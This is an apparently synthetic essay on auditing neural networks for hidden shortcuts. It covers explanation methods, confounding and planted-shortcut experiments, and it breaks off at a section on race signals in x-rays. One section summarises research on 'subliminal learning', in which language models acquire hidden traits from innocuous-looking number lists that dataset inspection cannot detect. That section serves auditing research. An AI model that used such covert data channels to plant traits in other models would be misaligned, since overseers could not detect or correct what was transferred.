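# Detecting Hidden Shortcuts in Neural Networks That No Available Concept Describes

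## Shortcuts, explanation vocabularies and unmeasured confounders

Shortcut learning is a neural network's tendency to get right answers by using a feature that merely correlates with them in its training data. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), sorts the rules a network could learn by which data they work on. Most rules fail on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both and fail only when the examples change in some systematic way, while the intended solution still works after such a change.

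Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location instead of shape. A test set from the same source as the training data could not have revealed this, since shape and location gave the same answers there. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean the rule the network learned, but for an audit it is more useful to apply the word to the feature. In that sense, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task should depend on.

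Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on x-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed its mistakes and saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. They measured the network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Cases without a drain are untreated, so missing them can be fatal.

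*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap, 0.85 against 0.77, in networks trained on a different collection. The gap could have another cause, since patients who get a drain may also have larger collapses that are easier to see. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) provides a sharper test. Its network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, but only 0.23 on images where the diseased patients had no drain and the others had one. If the second set were merely harder, the score would fall towards 0.5. A score of 0.23 means that the network usually rated a patient with only a drain as more likely to have a collapsed lung than a patient who actually had one.

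The radiologist could spot the drain because radiologists know what drains are. Any auditor describes findings using some set of concepts, called the explanation vocabulary. A named concept is a feature in that vocabulary that the auditor can label or compute for each input. An unnamed feature is a property of the input that the model may use but that no concept in the vocabulary expresses.

### What explanation methods need in advance

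*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2022) groups the common post hoc explanation methods into three families: feature attribution, concept activation and training point ranking.

Feature attribution on images produces a heat map. In the simplest version, a program computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score for a class, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. This doesn't require anyone to supply a concept, but the map only marks locations, so the viewer has to work out which property of a location mattered. A bright patch at the edge of the lung could indicate a collapsed lung or a tube passing through that area. *Mask of Truth*, a study that masked parts of medical images, describes this problem in photographs of the eye, where a network can focus on the correct region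 but use the wrong feature within it.

Concept activation instead starts with a concept the auditor chooses. Its best-known form is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For example, an auditor can use TCAV to test whether stripes matter when a network classifies a picture as a zebra.

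The auditor collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records each picture's activations at one chosen layer. These activations are a long list of numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a space of many dimensions. A linear classifier, trained to separate the striped points from the random ones, finds a flat boundary between them. The vector *v* at right angles to that boundary is the concept activation vector, the direction in which the activations move as pictures become more striped.

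Next come pictures of actual zebras. For a zebra picture *x* with activations *a*, let *h*(*a*) be the network's score for "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to stripes is its rate of change as *a* moves a tiny distance ε along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero.

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. Even two random sets of pictures yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep the concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

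One experiment with TCAV used pictures with captions written into them. The networks' accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether each depended more on the picture or the words, and TCAV scores closely matched this result. Fifty people who saw heat maps of the same networks correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But TCAV scores only the concepts a user supplies, so an auditor who tests a pneumothorax network for six clinical signs won't learn whether it relies on a chest drain.

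The third family ranks training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace a prediction back to the training points most responsible for it. They estimate how the model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the result on the input in question. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction if that example were removed from the training set. The auditor must then find what the top-ranked examples have in common, which may be several things. If the top ten are all x-rays with drains, they are also all x-rays of sick adults, perhaps from the same machine. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution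 Methods* (2026) also warns that any single ranking method may give an incomplete view of what influenced a model.

Only TCAV takes a concept as an input to its calculation, but in practice the other two families also depend on one. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who uses a heat map or a ranking to check for a shortcut to test it on inputs that contain the suspected signal, which requires already having a signal to suspect. In their tests, none of the methods reliably exposed a signal that the user did not already suspect.

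### Three ways to be unnamed

A feature can be missing from the vocabulary because nobody thought to list it, as happened with the chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that a list of labels is limited by what its author understands, and that new treatments can make it obsolete at any time. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. The experimenters knew what odour was but had not thought to consider it. Such omissions are easy to repair once somebody thinks of the feature, because collecting examples is then routine.

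Other features are visible but have no name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players. They could see every stone, but whatever general pattern lay behind the move is still not understood. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn some unfamiliar concepts from a program. One objection is that ordinary language can describe anything, given enough sentences. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that a description too long to use in conversation stifles communication. For an audit, the objection is stronger than they allow, because a long, clumsy description is good enough if several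 people can apply it and agree on the results. TCAV works from examples rather than a description, and a person who can recognise a feature can sort pictures by it without naming it.

Networks can also use features that people cannot perceive. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns, which are very fine ripples in pixel values, almost invisible to the eye. No one can sort pictures by such a pattern just by looking. If the auditor had a program that measured it in each input, the pattern would count as a named concept. But somebody would first have to guess what to measure, without help from looking at the pictures.

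A name can also cover only part of a concept. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a single unit in a language model that researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity matched human ratings of sentiment reasonably well. They suspect that it differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Any such differences have no name either, and a familiar label makes them easy to overlook.

### Confounding, and the notation for comparing the two fields

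Epidemiologists have long dealt with influences missing from their records. Suppose a study follows 1,000 coffee drinkers and 1,000 people who don't drink coffee, and counts cases of a lung disease. Suppose also that coffee is harmless, but smoking raises the risk of the disease from 1% to 10%, and smokers drink more coffee.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 60 of 600 (10%) | 4 of 400 (1%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |
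| Non-drinkers | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

In the last column, coffee drinkers have 2.3 times the risk of people who don't drink coffee, but the ratio is 1 among both smokers and non-smokers. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause of the exposure (coffee) and the outcome (disease). If the investigators never collected data on smoking, it is an unmeasured confounder, and they see only the last column. They can still use a sensitivity analysis to work out how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

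The same table can describe an audit of a neural network. Let *X* be the input, *C* the named concepts, *U* an unnamed feature and *f*(*X*) the model's output. The coffee drinkers now stand for images that contain a named concept *C*, the smokers for images that contain *U*, and the cases of disease for images the model diagnoses as positive. The model responds to *U* and ignores *C*. An auditor who can label only *C* finds that positive diagnoses are 2.3 times as common in images that contain it, and wrongly reports that the model uses it.

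Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, produced this error in a controlled experiment. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they changed only the colour of a bar, the network's classification stayed the same, so colour had no effect on it. But TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports a related problem. When the directions for two concepts overlap inside a network, one concept can get a misleadingly high score because of the other.

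Machine learning papers often call the shortcut itself "the confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against this, using the example of classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. A bird's build determines both its group and where it lives, and therefore the background of its photograph. The background is the shortcut, but the common cause is the bird's build, which is what the network should use.

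The advice matters here because *U* can play two roles in an audit. If the auditor wants to measure how much the model relies on a named concept *C*, *U* is a nuisance that distorts the estimate, much as smoking distorts estimates of coffee's effect. In a search for hidden shortcuts, *U* is what the auditor is trying to find. Epidemiologists built their methods to deal with *U* as a nuisance, and whether those methods also help auditors find it is a separate question.

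### Encoding, reliance and the data

A feature is encoded if information about it is present in the data or in the model's internal state. A model relies on a feature if its output would change when the feature changed and all else stayed fixed. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the model's activations. A successful probe does not prove that the model relies on the feature.

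Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed why that is a mistake. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict tense from the networks' sentence representations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations. When the networks started from random ones, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

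*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe could read detailed parts of speech from BERT's final representations with 90% accuracy, and the starts of phrases with 85%. Deleting the directions that carried parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%. Deleting an equal number of random directions cut it to 56%, so part of the drop came from deleting that many directions, whatever they carried. Deleting the directions for phrase starts left accuracy at 94%. Word prediction therefore depended far more on parts of speech than on phrase starts, though the two were almost equally easy to read out. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, so the result applies to only one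 point in the network.

Kina and Petersen adjusted the chest x-ray network's scores separately for patients with and without a drain, and the AUC on the crossed images rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The network had encoded signs of the disease all along, but the drain had outweighed them. The adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so it can be used only for a shortcut that already has a name.

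Facts about a dataset can also be mistaken for facts about a trained model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body-mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which divide a model's output among features, in two ways. The first measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a given value, and the second measures how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Body-mass index got no credit under the first method but some under the second, because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs, even though the model never received it.

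Chen and colleagues defend both versions for different purposes. A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug's effect wants to learn about the data, and in the paper's simulation the observing version recovered more of the true genes. An auditor asking what a particular model relies on needs the forcing version. By the same reasoning, finding that an odd feature predicts the labels in a training set shows only that a model could use it as a shortcut. The auditor has to examine the model to find out whether it does.

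### What an auditor can do that an epidemiologist cannot

An auditor can run the model on an image, change the image, and run it again as many times as needed, with nothing else changing between runs. An epidemiologist usually cannot repeat an exposure this way, because the same people cannot both smoke for thirty years and abstain over the same period. Goyal and colleagues add that the concepts in an image can affect the output only through the image, and that the auditor has direct access to the mechanism that leads from image to output.

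*U* therefore differs from the smoking habit in the coffee study, because smoking was not recorded anywhere in the data. The network responds only to what is in *X*, and the auditor has every pixel of *X*, so *U* is a part of the recorded data that no available concept describes.

This is a large advantage, but it doesn't let an auditor adjust for *X* the way an epidemiologist who has recorded smoking can adjust for it, by comparing drinkers and non-drinkers who smoke the same amount. Two images that agree in every pixel also contain the same concepts. The alternative is to edit images, but changing only *C* requires knowing which pixels belong to *C*. Goyal and colleagues used a second network to generate edited images, and they warn that it can learn the same correlations and add cars when it is supposed to add bicycles. Edits can also produce images unlike any in the real data, and a model's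 behavior on those may be poor evidence of its behavior on a patient's image.

With the chest drain, looking through the errors once was enough to notice a problem and identify its cause, and the labelled subsets then gave an idea of how much it mattered. When people cannot perceive a feature, an auditor may manage one of these tasks without the others. They might notice that the output changes while every named concept stays constant, and have no idea why. Epidemiology's tools also handle these tasks separately. Negative controls, which are tests where the effect of interest is impossible, help detect a hidden factor, and E-values help bound its influence, but neither identifies it. In the coffee study, an investigator could calculate exactly how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain the whole association, and still not know that the factor was smoking.

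## Laboratory experiments with patterns people cannot see or do not suspect

Image classifiers respond to patterns that people cannot see but that carry information about what a picture shows. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations work because they change patterns that the network uses to predict what an image shows. Many researchers had regarded the errors as aberrations caused by the mathematics of high-dimensional spaces or by too little training data.

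Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number and has an average of zero. How furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a faint ripple that only a computer could measure. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly above zero, meaning that *f* tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to every input. Ilyas and colleagues set out to isolate features that are useful but not robust.

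For each training picture, the researchers chose a new class *t*, computed a tiny change that made an ordinary trained classifier assign the picture to *t*, and labelled the altered picture *t*. A person might see a normal photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

In one version they chose the label *t* at random, so the visible content of a picture gave almost no information about its label. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing.

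| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The first classifier changed its answer when only the imperceptible pattern changed, so it relied on that pattern. Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%, so the second network's accuracy shows that such patterns predict the true class of ordinary pictures.

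Gabriel Goh objected that the tiny changes might leak some visible information about the new class. Goh measured the leak and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy when the labels were random. It doesn't explain the results under the fixed rule well, because there the visible content points to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule is therefore better evidence that networks use imperceptible patterns than the 63.3% with random labels. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything that works on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and claim only that useful imperceptible patterns exist and that networks use them.

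Ilyas and colleagues also found evidence that the second network had not merely copied quirks of the first. They trained five different network designs on the altered pictures, and the designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This suggests that different networks pick up similar patterns from ordinary data. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) applied the same procedure during adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist such alterations, and still found useful fragile patterns in the altered pictures.

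Whether these patterns are shortcuts depends on what the task is meant to depend on. They still predict the label on new pictures from the same source, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. They conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is slightly too strong, because if an auditor could establish that about a third of a score came from something that can't be shown to people, saying so would be both meaningful and faithful.

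### Traits passed between language models through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a related effect, which they called subliminal learning, in language models. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train another copy, the student, on the remaining lists without giving it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

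Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for the signal in the numbers. A simple classifier trained to distinguish lists from a teacher with a preference from control lists reached an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. No particular number revealed the preference, although a classifier this simple could miss a signal spread over combinations of numbers.

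In the original experiments, transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. Later work found that transfer can occur without a shared base model, though it can be far weaker between unrelated models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the training texts and the model size, and found statistically significant transfer in every combination it tested. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million lists, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student built on Llama, a different model family, did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

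*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector because the vector makes the teacher's numbers slightly easier to predict. A steering vector is a direction that pushes a model toward some trait when a researcher adds it to the model's activations. Traits that steering could not produce, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not transfer through numbers either. A model's steering vectors also improved predictions most reliably on text that the same model had written, which would explain why students unrelated to the teacher learn less.

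The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of replies before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of replies when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty, so an auditor using the wrong prompt would have found almost no effect.

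Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They took lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much training on each number would push a model toward naming a chosen animal, such as an elephant, as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left selected numbers out of what it had to learn, and its stated favourite changed. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained by the same recipe from different random starting points. The note is preliminary, but it implies that auditors could not detect such an effect by inspecting the training data alone, because random lists contain no message about elephants and their effect depends on which model trains on them.

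Subliminal learning shows that a dataset can encode information that changes a model's behavior but that a reader of the dataset cannot see. The researchers know which trait they put in, but they have no description of the pattern in the numbers that carries it. This is not quite shortcut learning, because the student model is not using a feature of each input to get right answers.

Some methods can nevertheless name the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searched for a written instruction that best explained the preferences in a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. A language model then read the instruction and made five guesses about how training on the data might change a student model. For almost every student model, at least one of three searches produced an instruction for which the guesses usually included the hidden trait. On random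 control data, the success rate was close to zero. The instructions also contained invented material. One described flattery but also mentioned carbohydrates, and an auditor who didn't know the hidden trait would have to decide which part to believe.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a different kind of trace. When researchers used a steering vector to give the teacher its trait, that vector correlated with the direction in which the data would push a student's weights. This might let an auditor check a dataset for a trait they already suspect.

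### Three planted shortcuts

To test whether explanation methods reveal a shortcut, a researcher needs a model whose shortcut is known. Adebayo and colleagues made such models by planting shortcuts in three collections of images: x-rays of children's hands, which a network sorts into five stages of development; x-rays of knees, which it grades for arthritis; and photographs of ten breeds of dog. The shortcuts were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each appeared in the training images of only one class. For example, the tag marked the hand x-rays of children before puberty.

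They then checked whether the network had learned to rely on the tag. They collected images that lacked the tag and that the network had not assigned to the tagged class, added the tag, and measured the fraction that the network now assigned to that class. If the fraction exceeded 0.85, they called the network a spurious model. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and all classes. This score measures reliance in the strict sense, since only the tag changes between the two runs.

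For heat maps, they tested four ways of calculating which pixels matter. They compared maps using structural similarity, a measure on which two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. They made these comparisons:

- **Known shortcut:** the spurious model's map of an image with the shortcut, against an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high score is good.
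- **Unknown shortcut:** the spurious model's map of an image without the shortcut, against the normal model's map of the same image. This imitates an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would cause concern.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of an image with the shortcut, against the spurious model's map of it. A high score is bad, because the map would incriminate a model that ignores the shortcut.

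The results for the hand x-rays were as follows.

| Comparison | Shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known shortcut | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown shortcut | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown shortcut | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
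| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag quite well when it was in the image, and the stripes about as well. The maps did badly on the blur, even though the test images contained it. Guided Backprop scored best on a known tag but worst on false alarms. All four methods tended to highlight the tag even in networks that ignored it, so a bright tag on a heat map is weak evidence that the network uses it.

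Adebayo and colleagues tested for each shortcut by name with TCAV, which scores concepts the auditor supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also tested whether ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, scored differently in a spurious model. They found no statistically significant difference, though this does not show that there is none. Rankings of training images exposed a shortcut only when the image under examination contained it. A common quality measure for such rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, improved in the spurious models and so could give false confidence.

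They also tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to propose them. It isolated the tag in its own segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Two hundred people then judged models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. They saw either heat maps (made with SmoothGrad), TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control group, only the model's predictions. Some learned in advance that the model might rely on certain shortcuts, and the others, the blinded group, did not. Each participant rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The median ratings were:

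| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV worked for people who had. The second claim fits the medians, since 2 is the only median that amounts to a rejection. The first needs qualifying, because unwarned participants with heat maps or TCAV scores gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious model a 3, while those without explanations gave both a 4. The paper marks the lower ratings as statistically significant. Influential images lowered the normal model's rating as much as the spurious model's, which looks like general distrust, but heat maps and TCAV scores seem to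 have made people somewhat warier of the spurious model in particular. Still, a median of 3 would not have stopped the model from being used, and a rating can't show whether anyone worked out what was wrong.

In the unknown case, a low similarity score is supposed to be a good result, and three of the four heat map methods scored low, between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag across all three collections and between 0.22 and 0.38 for the blur. By the paper's own rule of thumb, these methods' maps from the spurious and normal models were only weakly similar, even on images without a shortcut. Only Guided Backprop, which scored 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps similar enough to support the claim that an auditor would see nothing unusual.

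The low scores are not necessarily successes, because an auditor usually has only one model and no matching clean model to compare it with. Heat maps may also differ between any two networks trained from different random starting weights, even if neither uses a shortcut. None of the three comparisons is between two normal models, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the difference came from the shortcut.

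### Information in explanations that people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, supplied much of the missing comparison. They argued that if explanations contain information about a shortcut, a classifier should learn to extract it. For each planted shortcut (a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, each from different starting weights. They trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to judge whether a network relied on the shortcut, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean the explanations held no usable information.

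The networks sorted simple computer-generated pictures of shapes. On one collection, 3dshapes, the classifier judged heat maps correctly at least 98.7% of the time for every shortcut. Its accuracy was still at least 98.4% on pictures that came from unaffected classes and did not contain the shortcut. On the other collection, dSprites, its accuracy on such pictures was only between 59% and 69%. Influential training images did better than heat maps on dSprites and worse on 3dshapes, while extracted concepts usually did worst.

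The classifier worked on new networks, so it must have detected differences that recur whenever a network uses the shortcut, beyond the variation between random starts. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of these differences in the heat maps, though they did not test this with people. They also criticised the earlier similarity measures. In a trial with artificial heat maps, the unknown-shortcut comparison barely distinguished maps that were correct by design, which scored 0.991, from pure noise, which scored 0.996.

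This doesn't overturn the practical finding of Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier was trained on 70 networks that relied on the same shortcut it was later tested for, and Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each shortcut. An auditor who could prepare such examples would already know the shortcut. Their experiments leave open the more useful question of whether a classifier trained on many different planted shortcuts would detect a new one. Even if it did, it would not show what the shortcut was.

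*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) seems at first to contradict the pessimistic result. The researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest x-rays and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive cases. For images in which adding the shortcut reversed the network's answer, they measured what share of the shortcut's pixels was among the 10% that the explanation ranked as most important, and how much the explanation changed when they removed the shortcut.

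SHAP and Attri-Net did well. SHAP, which hides parts of an image in various combinations to estimate how much each part contributes, was excellent at finding the tag but had difficulty with the thin lines. Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps, had the best overall balance. Guided Backprop highlighted the shortcut about equally whether or not the network used it, as its false alarms on the hand x-rays would suggest.

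Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding shortcuts. But their calculations use images that contain the shortcut and a record of which pixels belong to it, so they test the case where the shortcut is already known. They call experiments with people the ultimate assessment and leave them for later. Their design is more realistic in one respect, because real test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcuts, as the chest drains did. Restricting the auditor to images without the shortcut makes the unknown case harder than it often is in practice. *Attri-Net* (2024) gives an example of a lucky find. After the network had trained on x-rays with a planted tag, its summary image for an enlarged heart contained the text "CXR-ROOM1", which a person could read without suspecting a tag in advance.

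### Tests on sound, text and an unplanted artefact

More recent methods use a model to propose concepts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five sounds in training recordings and found that the classifiers had learned four of them as shortcuts. Its pipeline described three of the four clearly, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts for classifiers that had not learned one. This is a better result for unsuspected shortcuts than any in the x-ray experiments, but all the planted sounds had ordinary names.

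*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. It proposes a cue that might be linked to some label, such as a word that often occurs in positive reviews, and collects texts that contain the cue but for which that label is wrong. It then compares how often the classifier gives these texts the label with how often it does so when the cue is absent. If the rate is significantly higher with the cue, a second stage edits the texts to test whether the cue has a causal effect. This stage is needed because a harmless word, like "coffee" in the earlier example, could pass the first test because it is associated with the real cue.

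Explanations have also exposed artefacts that nobody planted. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examined a network that predicts lung cancer risk from scans. It identified the regions the network attended to and estimated how much each contributed to the prediction. Some regions lay outside the patient's body, including one that contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. In another scan, of a patient without cancer, two electrodes on the skin together accounted for 50% of the predicted risk. So people can discover a shortcut they had not suspected, at least when it is a compact object that appears in the images they inspect and that they can recognise once a map highlights it.

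### The limits of planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant only patterns they can describe. Adebayo and colleagues call their blurred background "non-visible", but they could name it, write a program to add it, and compute whether an image contains it. The same is true of the tags, stripes, squares, noise and wind. In these experiments, researchers have a description of the pattern but withhold it from the participants or the method. The experiments are therefore good models of shortcuts like the chest drain, which people overlooked but recognised as soon as they noticed it, but poor models of a feature that nobody could put into words even after seeing it.

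Planted shortcuts are also unusually strong and easy to separate from real evidence of disease. To count as spurious, a model had to change its answer for more than 85% of eligible images when the tag appeared. A real network may give a shortcut only modest weight alongside proper evidence, and the two may be correlated, as a chest drain is with the severity of a collapsed lung. A method's failure on a planted shortcut is therefore more informative than its success. If a method misses a blur covering the whole background, there is little reason to expect it to find something fainter, but a method that finds a hospital tag may still miss other shortcuts.

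A model is certified as "normal" if it ignores the tag, the stripes and the blur, but it may still rely on other shortcuts that nobody tested. If so, in some of the comparisons between spurious and normal models, both models relied on unknown shortcuts, and the spurious one also relied on a known shortcut.

The imperceptible patterns of Ilyas and colleagues might help solve part of the problem. A computer search produced these patterns, and nobody has a description of what they have in common, yet a researcher can add them to images and measure how often a network's answer changes. Researchers could use them to test explanation methods on a shortcut that they know a network relies on but cannot describe. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Cardozo and colleagues included such a test, so their results provide little evidence about how well explanation methods would handle a shortcut that even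 the experimenters could not name.

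## Race in medical images: a signal detected before anyone could say what it was

In 2022, a team of radiologists and computer scientists reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues) that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an x-ray, which radiologists had generally believed to be almost impossible. Earlier work, including *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had found that diagnostic networks missed disease more often in Black and female patients than in White and male ones, even when the networks received only the x-ray. The team wanted to explain how a network's errors could depend on race if nobody can see race in an x-ray.

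Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and they used patients' self-reported race. A network can't detect a social category directly, so it has to respond to some physical property of the image that tends to differ between the groups. That property might come from anatomy, illness, living conditions or the way a hospital takes its x-rays. Although the patients' records included their race, nobody had a name for the visual signal that revealed it.

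The team trained networks to classify patients as Asian, Black or White, using three large collections of chest x-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University. They calculated a separate AUC for each group against the other two. For example, the AUC for Black patients measures how often a random Black patient's x-ray gets a higher score for "Black" than a random Asian or White patient's.

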